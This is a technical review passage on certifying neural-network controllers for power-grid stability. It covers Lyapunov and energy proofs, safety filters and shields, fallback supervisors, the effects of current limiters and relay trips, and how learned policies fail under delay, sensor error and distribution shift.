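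Training only penalises violations of these conditions in the recorded data, so nothing guarantees that they hold between the samples. Wang and colleagues say one has to run the controller to see whether it stabilises the system. A verifier could not easily check the conditions between samples, because it needs the system's equations, and the method's main attraction is that it works without them. The controller also needs measurements from every inverter and the operating state the grid will have after the fault.

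That last requirement is awkward for any device-by-device method, because the operating state depends on the whole grid. *Compositional and Equilibrium-Free Stability Certification for Power Systems* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) avoids it by defining the supply rate through the rates of change of a device's input and output. The storage function is then zero wherever the device is at rest. For the generator, it would use speed and acceleration, which are both zero at rest whatever the angle, instead of the distance to 30 degrees. Each device must satisfy its own inequality within a stated region, and the network connecting the devices must satisfy one more. Together, these inequalities prove convergence to a set of possible operating states.

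This framework could suit a grid code well because a manufacturer could certify an inverter without knowing where it will be installed or revealing its design to other manufacturers. The framework can also include extra controller equations, presumably including those of a neural policy that uses only local measurements. But the device equations must have continuous first and second derivatives, so the framework excludes ReLU networks and does not directly cover devices with abrupt limits or switching.

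### A stability condition inside the training

*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, by Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, combines imitation learning with a Lyapunov condition in a microgrid controller. A microgrid is a small grid that can run on its own, here on diesel generators and wind turbines. After a sudden loss of power, a wind turbine can briefly deliver more by slowing its rotor, and the neural network sets how much more.

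The network learns to imitate an expert, which is an optimisation program that takes the size of the disturbance as an input and finds the least control effort that keeps the frequency above a limit. The network doesn't receive that size and must compute its action from four variables: generator speed, mechanical power, valve position and the turbine's rotor speed. A linear controller could imitate the expert for one disturbance but not for several of different sizes.

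To prove stability, Kamal and colleagues replace each neuron's activation function φ by everything they need to know about it. The common activation tanh, for instance, always lies between zero and its input v. In general, an activation that stays between the lines αv and βv satisfies

$$(\varphi - \alpha v)(\beta v - \varphi) \ge 0,$$

which engineers call a sector bound. With a quadratic Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx, the stability condition is

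$$V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\varphi_i - \alpha v_i)(\beta v_i - \varphi_i) < 0, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

for all values of x and φ that are not all zero. The sum can't be negative for the real network, so V has to fall at every step. Because everything here is quadratic, the condition reduces to a matrix inequality, and a suitable change of variables makes it convex. Training alternates between copying the expert and satisfying the inequality, until the two agree within a tolerance. A careful certificate would check the inequality once more with the final weights.

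The proof uses a linear model with these four variables. Such a model has no runaway or 150-degree point, so it cannot represent loss of synchronism, and stability in it does not establish a region of attraction for the real microgrid. The proof also does not cover the frequency limit. The network learned by imitation to stay within that limit, and some runs on the linear model slightly breached it.

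The detailed simulation provides separate, fairly encouraging evidence. It used a modified 33-node test system with two diesel generators and three wind turbines, and a lower frequency limit of 59.5 hertz. After a 0.75-megawatt disturbance, the frequency fell to about 59.35 hertz without the neural network and about 59.5 with it. When a second neural network controlled another turbine, both generators stayed within the limit even though the two networks didn't communicate. But the proof covers only one network and leaves out a deadband that sets small outputs to zero. Kamal and colleagues also don't compare their controller with an unrestricted neural network, so it is unclear how much the stability condition reduces performance.

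### Filtering the network's actions

All these methods require access to the network's design or training. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) points out that grid operators may be unable to verify each new controller, and that manufacturers may not want to share their algorithms. It proposes safety filters, which check each action before the system carries it out and replace any action that a model predicts would take the system out of a safe set. If the filter works for every action the network might propose, nobody needs to certify the network itself.

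A barrier function gives one rule for when to intervene. Suppose the generator's speed deviation must not exceed 0.25, and set h = 0.25 − w. The barrier condition h' ≥ −αh then becomes a lower bound on the power that the battery draws:

$$u \;\ge\; 1 - 0.1\,w - 2\sin d - \alpha\,(0.25 - w).$$

The filter computes the right-hand side at every moment. If the network's action is at least that large, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the filter raises it to that value, making the smallest correction that satisfies the condition.

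If a fault opens the line, the 2 sin d term disappears. At the limit of 0.25, the bound is then 0.975, and the battery has to absorb almost all of the generator's output. A filter that hasn't been updated for the open line still subtracts 2 sin d. At an angle of 30 degrees, it computes a bound of −0.025, so it allows the network to take no action while the machine accelerates at nearly the full rate.

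A filter can also fail when its model is right. If the battery can absorb only 0.5, no available action satisfies the bound. Even if the battery runs at full power from the start, the deviation passes 0.25 after about 0.09 seconds.

The system can also stay within the speed limit without recovering. With the line open and the speed deviation held at 0.25, the angle drifts from 30 to 150 degrees in about 1.5 seconds. A filter for recovery would need a barrier function that includes the angle, such as one based on the energy.

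Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, apply this to a larger grid. Their ideal filter provably keeps the frequency within its limits, but only in a linear model with unlimited power and complete information about the grid. They therefore design a local approximation for each inverter, which adds power when the frequency is falling faster than a constant times the remaining margin. If the constant is 10 per second and 0.05 hertz remain, for example, the threshold is 0.5 hertz per second. Measuring the rate of change directly avoids the mistake with the open line, because the measurement includes the effect of the fault, but the filter then depends on how quickly and accurately it can measure that rate.

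Tests of the local filters used a detailed electrical model of a modified 39-bus system, with sudden load increases of 300, 150 and 75 megawatts. The frequency was allowed to vary by up to 0.07 hertz either side of normal. It fell below this range at several inverters without the filters, but stayed within it at every inverter with them, both in the detailed model and in the simple one used for the design.

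Two further tests show that this success depends on inverter power and filter speed. When power was limited, the inverters at buses 34 and 36 reached their maximum output and the frequency at bus 36 fell below the limit. Slowing the filters caused no violations for time constants up to about 0.012 seconds. Beyond that, violations began at smaller time constants and grew larger in the detailed model than in the simple one, so an engineer relying on the simple model would accept filters that are too slow.

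The supervised controller was ordinary droop, which changes its output smoothly. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese's bound on the filter's error is larger when loads and scheduled powers change faster. A neural policy that makes its inverter's output jump would affect the filter in much the same way, so the policy's behaviour would still matter. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) lists several open questions about such filters, including how to guarantee that a permitted action exists when power and energy are limited, and how to keep the closed loop stable when filters interact with different devices.

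### A shield for line switching

Line switching consists of discrete actions, so a filter can simply simulate each proposal. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, lets a network propose either no action or the disconnection of one line. The shield simulates the next step and vetoes the proposal if any line would carry more than 98 per cent of its limit. The grid then does nothing. Malik combined this shield with an ordinary policy and with a two-level policy that first chooses a broader goal:

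| Test | Controller | Average steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak line loading (limit = 1) | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid after a line outage | Ordinary policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Ordinary policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid, no retraining | Ordinary policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield without the two-level policy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
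| | Two-level policy alone | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The results for the small grid suggest that safety depends on the quality of the policy, although Malik describes the two as independent. With the ordinary policy, the shield tripled the survival time, but the average peak loading was still 14 per cent above the limit. The likely reason is that the shield's fallback is to do nothing, which is also unsafe after an outage, when a line may already be heading for overload. The two-level policy did much better with the same shield, which intervened only about once in four runs, so most of the improvement must come from the policy.

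The large-grid results reveal little about the shield's effect, because the ordinary policy survived every run without it. The perfect score on the small grid comes from only 20 runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. The shield also predicts each step with the same simulator used to represent the grid in the tests, so its model is never wrong. The exact numbers deserve some caution because the paper reads like a draft. It still contains instructions for replacing its figures, and in one place it says the shield searches for the nearest safe action instead of doing nothing.

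A filter that checks only one step ahead can approve an action that leads to a state from which every next action causes an overload. It avoids this only if, from every state in its safe set, some permitted action keeps the grid in that set. Proving this is about as hard as proving that a controller works, but the proof doesn't have to be repeated for each new neural network.

### Falling back on a simpler controller

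A supervisor can also switch entirely to a controller that is proved to recover. For the generator, this fallback could be plain droop, which has a proved region of energies below 1.37. Suppose the network's output stays between -0.5 and 0.5, and the supervisor checks the energy every 0.1 units of time, or 18 milliseconds. Inside the proved region, any such network can raise the energy by at most about 0.055 between checks. The supervisor can therefore leave the network in control up to an energy of 1.31 and switch to droop above that. This works for any network that stays within the output limit.

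This protects the generator from the learned controller but not from the fault. After the line has been open for two units of time with no control, the generator's energy is about 2.95, which puts it far outside the region where droop control is certain to work. A better controller might have braked the generator during the fault, so the learned controller's performance still affects which faults the generator survives.

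If the supervisor returns control to the network as soon as the energy is below 1.31, a bad network can push the energy back up, and the two controllers may alternate forever. The generator then stays in the proved region but never recovers. The network might also keep the energy around 1, where the supervisor does not step in. To force recovery, the supervisor also needs a deadline. For example, droop could take over permanently if the energy is not close to zero within ten seconds.

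Some designs can rule out endless switching of the safety filter. *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) uses a filter based on a barrier function to keep an inverter's current below its maximum. Under one further assumption, the paper proves that the filter switches on only finitely many times and then stays off. After that, the inverter runs on its normal controller alone, so any guarantee that it settles has to come from that controller. The paper's normal controller is a conventional design with its own analysis. If an uncertified neural network replaced it, the current would still stay within its limit as long as the filter works, but nothing would guarantee that the inverter returns to its operating state.

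Switching is much easier to handle if both controllers share a Lyapunov function. When the generator's network and its fallback both satisfy the sign condition, the energy never rises under either, so the supervisor can switch between them at any time and any number of times. But then the manufacturer must build the sign condition into the network or the operator must verify it, and the supervisor was added to avoid this.

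## What changes when limits and switching make the dynamics non-smooth?

Safety filters and fallback controllers act through equipment that has limits, and relays and breakers can change the grid while it is still recovering. When equipment reaches a limit or a switch operates, the closed-loop equations or their slopes change abruptly, making the system non-smooth. A certificate that is correct for the smooth equations can therefore be wrong for the actual equipment.

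### Four sources of abrupt change

The simplest source of non-smoothness is actuator saturation. A battery delivers the power its controller commands up to its maximum, and stays at that maximum for any larger command. Its power changes continuously with the command, but the slope of the response drops to zero at the limit. A ReLU network has the same kind of kink wherever two of its linear pieces meet.

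Current limiting in an inverter changes the equations as well as the slope. According to *Quantitative Stability Region Estimation of Grid-Forming Inverters with Current Limiting* (Zhang, Huang and Wu, 2026), an inverter typically tolerates about 1.5 to 2 times its rated current, compared with 5 to 7 times for a rotating generator. At its limit, the inverter controls its current instead of its voltage, so it follows different equations until the current falls. Its angle does not jump when the mode changes. Some designs also freeze an integrator in the voltage control, which makes the integrator's rate of change drop abruptly to zero.

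Discrete events, such as a relay trip or a line switching, change the equations and make part of the state jump. Zhang (2013), in *Optimization Approach to Parametric Tuning of Power System Stabilizer*, separates switching events from reset events. When a line opens, voltages and power flows jump to new values because they must satisfy Kirchhoff's laws at every instant. A reset event changes a discrete quantity, such as a transformer's tap position or a relay's logic state. A generator's angle and speed don't jump in either case, because finite power takes time to change them.

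Small-disturbance analysis uses the slopes at the operating state. It works if that state lies well inside one mode, but it ignores the other modes. A kink in the controller doesn't invalidate a Lyapunov proof, because V′ = ∇V·f depends on the value of f, not its slope. A kink in V does cause trouble, because V has no single slope there. A change of mode can also break the proof, since V may fall under one set of equations and rise under the other, so a verifier has to check the equations of every mode the system can enter. Sampling doesn't use slopes, but the simulator must represent every limit and event correctly.

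### A battery with a limit

Suppose a neural network that controls the generator's battery has learned strong droop, u = w. This removes the runaway because the total damping of 1.1 balances the turbine at a speed deviation of about 0.9, which is too slow for the machine to keep turning against the pull of the line.

Now limit the battery's power to 0.2 in either direction. Once the speed deviation exceeds 0.2, the battery can't draw any more, and the balance becomes

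$$0.1\,w + 0.2 = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = 8.$$

At that speed the machine can keep turning, so the runaway is possible again. In simulation, the generator with the unlimited battery recovers from a forward speed jump of 3. With the limited battery it recovers only from jumps up to about 2.0, and a jump of 3 leads to the runaway.

A certificate calculated for u = w would certify recovery from almost every state, including many from which the machine runs away. Small-disturbance tests would not reveal the mistake, because the battery never reaches its limit in small swings.

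The energy proof still covers jumps up to 1.65 because it depends only on the sign of the battery's output, which no limit can reverse. A certificate based on slope bounds also holds if its permitted range includes zero, since the limit either leaves a slope unchanged or sets it to zero. Certificates that depend on the amount of damping no longer hold.

Including the limit in a verifier is easy. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) writes it with ReLU functions, which for a limit of 0.2 gives

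$$\mathrm{sat}(u) = -0.2 + \max\big(0,\; 0.4 - \max(0,\; 0.2 - u)\big).$$

With a limit of 0.2, a request of 1 gives 0.2 and a request of 0.1 gives 0.1. The limit amounts to two extra ReLU layers, which verifiers can represent exactly, for instance as the mixed-integer linear constraints in *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024). If the controller acts in discrete steps, the Lyapunov function V only has to be lower after each step, so its slope in time doesn't matter. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) uses a discrete-time model for systems whose controller and physics are both piecewise linear.

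The limit may be harder to determine than to include in the certificate, because it depends on the battery's charge. A full battery cannot charge at all, and the largest forward jump the generator can absorb then drops back to 1.8. A careful analysis would treat the limit as a range and prove recovery for the worst value in it.

### When a limiter upsets the simulation

Many controllers contain an integrator, which adds up past errors. If the actuator is at its limit, the error persists and the integrator keeps growing, which can cause a large overshoot or oscillations later. *On the equivalence of proportional-integral and proportional-resonant controllers with anti-windup* (2016) describes this effect, called windup, and a common remedy, stopping the integrator while the actuator is saturated. It also warns that an abrupt stopping rule may make the controller chatter, or switch back and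 forth very rapidly.

Chattering can also be an artefact of the simulation. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Modeling and Simulation of Anti-Windup Proportional-Integral Controller*, studied the limiter that an IEEE standard recommends for models of generator excitation. They steadily lowered the controller's input and simulated the result with three common numerical methods. With one-millisecond steps, the two methods that compute each step without iterating repeatedly locked and unlocked the integrator until the input had fallen to about 0.06.

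The third method repeats each time step until all the equations agree, and at 3.709 seconds it got stuck. Whenever it unlocked the integrator, the output rose above the limit, which locked the integrator, and the output then fell below the limit again. Simulation programs usually shorten the step when this happens, but here only a step longer than 0.19 seconds would have removed the conflict, which is much too long for simulating a fault. A step below 0.34 milliseconds did let the program continue, but only because the disagreement then fell within its error tolerance.

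Limiters act mostly in severe disturbances, so the simulation runs that get stuck when a limiter acts are the kind most likely to fail. A stuck run has no outcome, but discarding it would tend to inflate the estimated recovery rate. Counting it as a failure keeps the estimate conservative. Rerunning some of the disturbances with a different numerical method would show whether the solver affects the rate.

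Another way to avoid the difficulty is to replace the limiter with a steep smooth curve. *Analysis of Bifurcations in a Power System Model with Excitation Limits* did this for a generator and found that even the smoothed limiter could change the system's behaviour drastically. Smoothing makes the mathematics easier, but a proof about the smooth curve does not automatically cover the real limiter.

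### An operating state that vanishes

The limited battery left the operating state where it was. Current limiting can remove it altogether.

If an inverter with the generator's equation replaces the machine and its limiter acts at 45 degrees, the delivered power is K sin d up to that angle and falls beyond it. At K = 2, the inverter delivers P = 1 at 30 degrees. If the grid voltage slowly sags, K falls and the operating angle rises, reaching 45 degrees at K = 1.41. Below that value of K, the inverter cannot deliver P = 1 at any angle, so it has no operating state. Without the limiter, the operating state would last until K = 1.

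The small-disturbance test does not show that the operating state is about to vanish, because swings die out as e^(−0.05t) both at K = 2 and just before that point. Without the limiter, the swings would become slower and slower as K approached 1, which operators could notice.

The region of attraction does show a warning sign, though. The falling part of the power curve has an unstable equilibrium. As K falls, this equilibrium approaches the operating state until the two meet at 45 degrees, and the smallest disturbance that destabilizes the system shrinks to zero. This is a good reason to track measures of recovery from large disturbances near a limiter, even when the decay rate looks satisfactory.

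A boundary-equilibrium bifurcation occurs when a changing parameter pushes an equilibrium onto the boundary between two modes. *Twenty Hopf-like bifurcations in piecewise-smooth dynamical systems* (2019) distinguishes two cases. In persistence, a single equilibrium continues into the new mode, although it may lose its stability there or give way to a lasting oscillation. In a non-smooth fold, the equilibrium meets a second one and both disappear. Simpson (2024) proved in *Nonsmooth folds as tipping points* that, in general, the simplified equations near the boundary allow no bounded motion after the fold. A system that had settled at the equilibrium must therefore move to some distant state.

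*Analytical Prediction of Equilibrium Existence in Current-Limited Grid-Forming Inverters* (Lin, Preece and Papadopoulos, 2026) shows which case applies to a grid-forming inverter with a circular limiter, which scales the requested current down to the limit without changing its direction. In the paper's example, voltages are given as fractions of the normal voltage and powers as fractions of the rating.

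With the inverter set to deliver 0.70, the limiter acts when the grid voltage falls to 0.812. The operating state persists under current limiting until the voltage falls to 0.668, where the inverter can no longer deliver 0.70. With the inverter set to deliver 0.97, the limiter acts at 0.933, and the operating state vanishes at that same voltage.

The operating state persists if

$$A\sqrt{I^2V^2 - P^2} \;>\; H I^2,$$

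where I is the current limit, V the voltage the inverter tries to hold and P the power it is set to deliver. A and H depend on the line and on a capacitor in the inverter's output filter. A is close to 1 and H is close to the reactance of the line. The left side is therefore roughly the reactive power that the inverter can still supply at its current limit, and the right side is roughly what the line absorbs.

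For a setting of 0.97, the two sides are 0.2355 and 0.2362, so this setting is almost exactly at the changeover. The formulas also give a margin that shrinks as the setting rises toward that point. After the limiter acts, the voltage can fall by 0.14 at a setting of 0.70, by about 0.08 at 0.80 and by only 0.02 at 0.90.

A rising voltage is worse than a falling one. Lin and colleagues show that when the voltage rises, the operating state always vanishes as soon as the limiter acts, which happens at a voltage of 1.155 for a setting of 0.70. In their simulation of a nine-bus grid with one such inverter, the inverter's current and voltage followed the operating state until the limiter acted, then immediately swung away from it. When they slowly lowered the voltage instead, the inverter kept operating under current limiting for more than 80 seconds before it lost its operating state.

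A learned controller that adjusts an inverter's settings can itself cause this kind of loss. A higher voltage setting makes the limiter act earlier in a sag, so a controller that has learned to support the grid by raising the setting could lose the operating state it was meant to preserve. A stable decay rate at every setting tried in training would not rule this out. The formula of Lin and colleagues would check each new setting with little computation, provided that the inverter has a circular limiter and the grid's impedance is known.

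### One energy function for both modes

Even when an operating state exists, its region of attraction still has to be estimated. This is difficult because an inverter may enter and leave current limiting several times before it settles after a large fault. Earlier energy methods avoided this difficulty by requiring that the inverter never reach its limit after the fault, or that it follow a prescribed sequence of modes. Zhang, Huang and Wu remove both requirements.

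Their first type of inverter imitates a generator. Let d be its angle relative to the grid, w its frequency deviation, J its virtual inertia and D its damping. The energy is

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}Jw^2 + \int_{d_s}^{d}\big(P_e(s) - P\big)\,ds,$$

where P is the power setting, d_s the operating angle and P_e(s) the power that the inverter delivers at angle s. P_e has one formula for normal operation and another for current limiting. The integral simply carries on from one formula to the next, so W is continuous at the interface between them. In both modes W′ = −Dw², so the energy never rises.

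The proof also requires that trajectories cross the interface rather than stay on it, a behavior called sliding motion. Suppose the generator's battery charges at a power of 0.5 whenever the speed deviation exceeds 0.1, and otherwise does nothing. At 20 degrees and a deviation of 0.1, the machine speeds up at a rate of 0.31 without the battery and slows down at 0.19 with it. The deviation therefore stays at 0.1 while the battery switches on and off ever faster. Neither mode's equations alone describe this motion.

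The generator's energy still falls during sliding because it is a single smooth function that decreases in both modes. A function pieced together from two parts can rise during sliding even if it falls in each mode, so checking the modes separately would miss the problem. For example, let x move towards zero at speed 1 from either side, let y grow at a rate of 0.5, and take V = y + |x|. On both sides of x = 0, V falls at a rate of 0.5. Once x reaches zero it stays there, and V rises at a rate of 0.5 for as long as the sliding lasts.

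Zhang and colleagues' inverter almost always meets the condition, because its angle changes at the rate w in both modes, so it crosses the interface unless w is zero. When w is zero, it can stay on the interface only if power also balances at exactly that angle. The operating state then lies on the limit, as in a boundary-equilibrium bifurcation.

The region of attraction is, as usual, the set of all states around the operating state with less energy than the relevant unstable equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues enlarge it with extra terms that account for some of the energy damping removes later. For the lightly damped generator, the same refinement raises the proved speed jump only from 1.65 to about 1.67. Inverters can have much stronger damping, so they gain more.

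An experiment tested the theory by connecting a 1.5-kilovolt-ampere inverter to equipment that imitates a grid and applying voltage sags of increasing length. It compared three limiters. The circular limiter acts like a variable resistance. The embedded virtual impedance acts mostly like a variable reactance, which the software imitates. The threshold virtual impedance starts to act at 1.2 times the rated current, well below the other two limiters' hard limit of 1.7 times.

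| Limiter | Measured critical clearing time | Predicted by the switched energy function | Predicted by the older method, confined to normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 80 ms | 78 ms | 66 ms |
| Embedded virtual impedance | 136 ms | 118 ms | 56 ms |
| Threshold virtual impedance | 110 ms | 98 ms | 20 ms |

Every prediction is shorter than the measured time, as a proof of recovery requires. The new predictions are 2 to 13 per cent too short, and they rank the limiters correctly. The older method rates the circular limiter best, although that limiter performed worst in the experiment. An engineer who uses the certificate to choose between designs therefore needs it to rank them correctly as well as to be cautious.

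In one run, after a sag of 98 milliseconds, the inverter with the threshold limiter left current limiting at about 0.78 seconds, entered it again at 1.02 seconds and left it for good at about 1.2 seconds. The proof did not require predicting this sequence, because the energy decayed in both modes.

The same energy limit worked for sudden jumps in the grid's phase. With the embedded virtual impedance, the inverter recovered from the predicted critical jumps of 44 degrees forwards and 74 degrees backwards, and lost synchronism at 60 degrees forwards and 76 degrees backwards. The true forward limit could lie anywhere between 44 and 60 degrees. Zhang and colleagues also tested a second type of inverter, which synchronises through the voltage on its direct-current side. For two limiters, they predicted 36 and 52 milliseconds and measured 37 and 54.

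The experiment covers one inverter, controlled by a fixed rule, on an imitated grid. In a system with several inverters, each could affect when the others' limiters act, and Zhang and colleagues leave such systems to future work. Extending the result to a neural controller is easier if the controller only lowers the inverter's power setting by u(w) and meets the sign condition, because the energy then still falls in both modes. A network that also responds to voltage or current would need a new proof.

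### Relays with memory

A relay usually waits before it acts, so its next action depends on how long a measurement has been out of range. Engineers describe such equipment as a hybrid system, which mixes continuous motion with jumps. Odunlami, Netto and Susuki (2025), in *Hybrid dynamical systems modeling of power systems*, review several ways to write one down. A compact version is

$$x' = f(x) \;\text{ for } x \in C, \qquad x^{+} = g(x) \;\text{ for } x \in D,$$

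where C is the set of states in which the system moves continuously, D is the set in which a jump occurs, and x⁺ is the state just after the jump. The state x now includes discrete quantities such as whether a breaker is open. In one of the review's examples, a generator has two identical lines, and an overload on the first disconnects it and sends the power through the second. The equations of motion are the same before and after, and the jump changes only which line is in use.

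Most trips are more harmful. Suppose a relay disconnects the generator once its speed deviation has stayed above 0.5 for one unit of time (0.18 seconds). The energy proof guarantees that the generator, with no controller, recovers from a speed jump of 1.5. But in simulation the deviation takes about 1.14 units to fall below 0.5, so the relay disconnects the generator first. The energy falls the whole time until then, but the proof's equations stop applying when the relay acts.

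An engineer can repair the certificate in two ways. The first is to restrict it to states from which the relay never starts its timer. If the energy starts below 0.125, the speed deviation stays below 0.5 and the smooth proof remains valid, but the largest certified speed jump falls from 1.65 to 0.5. The second is to add the timer to the state and prove that it never runs out. This certifies more disturbances, but every relay adds at least one variable and one mode. Ten relays that can each be open or closed give 1,024 combinations.

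Sampling handles relays more easily, because a simulator only has to follow the events that occur in each run. The simulator must still include every relay that could act, with its true settings, because relays disconnected much of the generation in real blackouts such as the Iberian one. A recovery rate from a simulator without relays does not estimate the real grid's recovery rate. Odunlami and colleagues report that detailed event models also make estimates of a grid's state ten to a hundred times more accurate than smooth approximations of the same events do.

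### Operating states that move

Switching often moves the operating state. If a large consumer turns on and off repeatedly, the grid has one operating state when the consumer is on and another when it is off, and it may never settle at either.

Two stable modes can even be unstable in combination. Let the power fed into the generator alternate between 1 and 0.5. With either value held constant, the machine has a stable operating state, at 30 or about 14 degrees. Now suppose the power is 1 whenever the machine runs fast and 0.5 whenever it runs slow. Using the energy for the average power of 0.75, we get

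$$V' = 0.25\,|w| - 0.1\,w^2.$$

While the speed deviation is below 2.5, the switching adds more energy than damping removes, so the swings grow. A deviation of about 2 at the bottom of the energy well is already enough to lose synchronism. A neural policy that reacts to speed with the wrong sign could produce this pattern, even if each of its actions would be harmless when held constant.

If the switching is slow, the machine has time to settle between changes. Abdelgalil, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *Omega-Limit Sets and Input-to-State Stability in Power Grids With Switching Equilibria*, make this precise. They limit the number of switches in any period of length T to

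$$N \le N_0 + \frac{T}{\tau},$$

where N₀ allows for a short burst and τ is the average dwell time. With N₀ = 2 and τ = 10 seconds, for instance, the load may switch at most eight times in a minute. If τ is long enough, the grid's state converges to the neighbourhood of a bounded set that contains the different operating states and the paths between them.

The certificate therefore has to guarantee that the system stays close to a set, rather than that it returns to an operating state. This is acceptable only if the whole set lies within the grid's frequency limits. Abdelgalil and colleagues use a linear model in which every node has the same frequency, so their result cannot show whether machines lose synchronism.

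Controllers can also switch lines on purpose to help a grid recover. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, describe a method for a group of connected microgrids. Each permitted layout of lines k has its own operating state and its own function V_k, which is a neural network. At every moment the controller chooses the layout whose function is lowest. With two layouts, the condition on the first function is

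$$V_1' < c\,(V_1 - V_2), \qquad c \ge 0,$$

and the second has to meet the corresponding condition with its own constant. V₁ may rise while it is the larger of the two, because the first layout isn't in use then. When V₁ is the smaller, the right side is zero or negative, so V₁ must fall. The lower of the two functions therefore falls whichever layout is in use, and the grid converges to one of the operating states. A satisfiability solver checks the conditions in the usual loop of training and counterexamples.

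This method comes closer than the others here to certifying learned switching, but its conditions are demanding. Han and colleagues assume that the controller causes neither sliding nor infinitely many switches in a finite time. A real controller would have to wait between switches, and the proof does not include this delay. The networks need smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU. All the permitted layouts must remain available after a fault, so the method does not cover the loss of a line that any of these layouts uses.

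The functions also have to be ready before the fault, and they become invalid whenever operators change the microgrids' settings. Han and colleagues give 30 minutes as a typical interval between such changes. Recomputing the functions that often is manageable for a few microgrids, since m microgrids have only 3m − 1 variables, but a transmission grid is much larger and its lines take longer to switch.

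### Which certificates survive

Kinks in the controller are the least serious problem, while discrete events can invalidate almost any certificate that leaves them out:

| Source | Small-disturbance analysis | Lyapunov or energy proof | Neural network verifier | Sampled recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated actuator | Gives the same result with and without the limit | Survives if it uses only the sign of the action; fails if it relies on unlimited power | Survives if the analyst adds the limit, as two ReLU layers | Survives if the simulator includes the limit and handles anti-windup correctly |
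| Current limiting | Can miss the sudden loss of the operating state | Survives if the function falls in both modes, is continuous between them and trajectories do not slide | Has to cover both modes and the interface | Survives if the simulator changes mode at the right moment |
| Relay trips and line switching | Applies only until the next event | Survives if no event can occur in the region, or if the proof includes relay states and timers | The same, with many more cases to check | Survives if the simulator includes every relay that could act |
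| ReLU kinks | Survives unless the operating state lies on a kink | Survives kinks in the controller; kinks in V need separate treatment | Survives, since verifiers represent ReLU exactly | Survives |

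## How do neural policies fail in ways that recovery measures miss?

In all the calculations so far, the controller receives the true state of the grid without delay. Basin stability, for example, moves a generator to a new angle and speed, and the simulated controller then reads exactly that angle and speed. A real controller relies on measurements, which can be wrong, late or falsified. If x is the state, τ the delay and e the error, a controller that is meant to apply u(x(t)) really applies

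$$u\big(x(t-\tau) + e(t)\big).$$

Recovery measures vary the starting value of x but leave τ and e at zero. A further problem is that a neural policy can produce unreasonable outputs for inputs unlike its training data, even when every measurement is correct.

### Wrong, late and unfamiliar inputs

Basin stability can rank two controllers in the opposite order to their tolerance of delay. With strong droop, u = w, and perfect measurements, the single generator recovers from practically every starting point, so its basin stability is 1. If the speed measurement arrives late, the battery's response lags behind the swing, and once the delay is slightly more than a quarter of a swing, the battery adds energy faster than the natural damping removes it. In this model, any delay above 0.88 units (0.16 seconds) makes the operating state itself unstable. Plain droop, u = 0.1w, has a smaller region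 of attraction, but even with the worst delay it can only cancel the natural damping.

A constant sensor error can do as much harm. If the speed sensor reads more than 1 too low (about 0.9 hertz), strong droop feeds in more than 1 unit of power even when the machine is in step with the grid. This power and the turbine's output add up to more than 2, the most the line can carry, so no operating state is left.

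An attacker who can falsify a measurement will choose the error that does the most harm at each moment. Plain droop limits the damage, because a reading that is off by 0.1 changes the battery's power by only 0.01 at any speed. A neural network's output may be much more sensitive to measurement errors at some inputs than at others, and an attacker can look for those inputs.

Distribution shift occurs when a policy's inputs are unlike its training data. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies shifts by whether the change is in the starting states, the system's dynamics, the rewards, the observations or the way the policy is implemented. Wide sampling of starting states can expose the first kind, as it does for the network that copies droop only up to a speed deviation of 1. Finding the effect of a change in dynamics,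 such as a line outage, requires simulating the changed grid. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) does this by training its imitation networks on data from the full grid and the grid with any one of six lines out, and keeping outages of two other lines for testing.

| Failure | What happens | Would a basin computed with perfect measurements reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
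| Measurement error | Noise, a constant offset or a missing value changes the input | No |
| Delay | The input describes an earlier state | No |
| Manipulation | Someone chooses the errors to do the most harm | No |
| Distribution shift | The controller meets states or grid conditions that were rare or absent in training | Only if the sampled states and simulated grids include them |
| Chaos | Tiny differences grow until two trajectories have nothing in common | Only if the test requires the system to come to rest |
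| Unwanted attractor | The closed loop settles somewhere nobody intended | Only if enough starting states lead there and the test does not mistake it for recovery |

### Policies that make a simple system chaotic

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how trained policies respond to one tiny change in the state. They used seven simulated tasks: moving a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a cheetah run. On each task they trained three instances of three well-known algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. They then compared trajectories that started 0.0001 apart and calculated the maximal Lyapunov exponent,

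$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{\delta_0\to 0}\;\frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_0},$$

where δ₀ is the initial gap between two trajectories and δ_t the gap after t steps. (It shares only its name with the Lyapunov function.) If λ is negative, the gap closes. If λ is positive, the gap grows exponentially, and if the motion also stays within bounds, it is chaotic.

With no controller, the Lyapunov exponent was zero on every task. SAC and TD3 made it negative on the three simple tasks, so small errors died out. Dreamer V3 made those three tasks chaotic, with exponents between 0.015 and 0.033. All three algorithms produced chaos on the walker and cheetah tasks. Dreamer V3's exponent for the walking task was 0.16, which means a gap of 0.0001 between two states would grow to 1 in about 57 steps.

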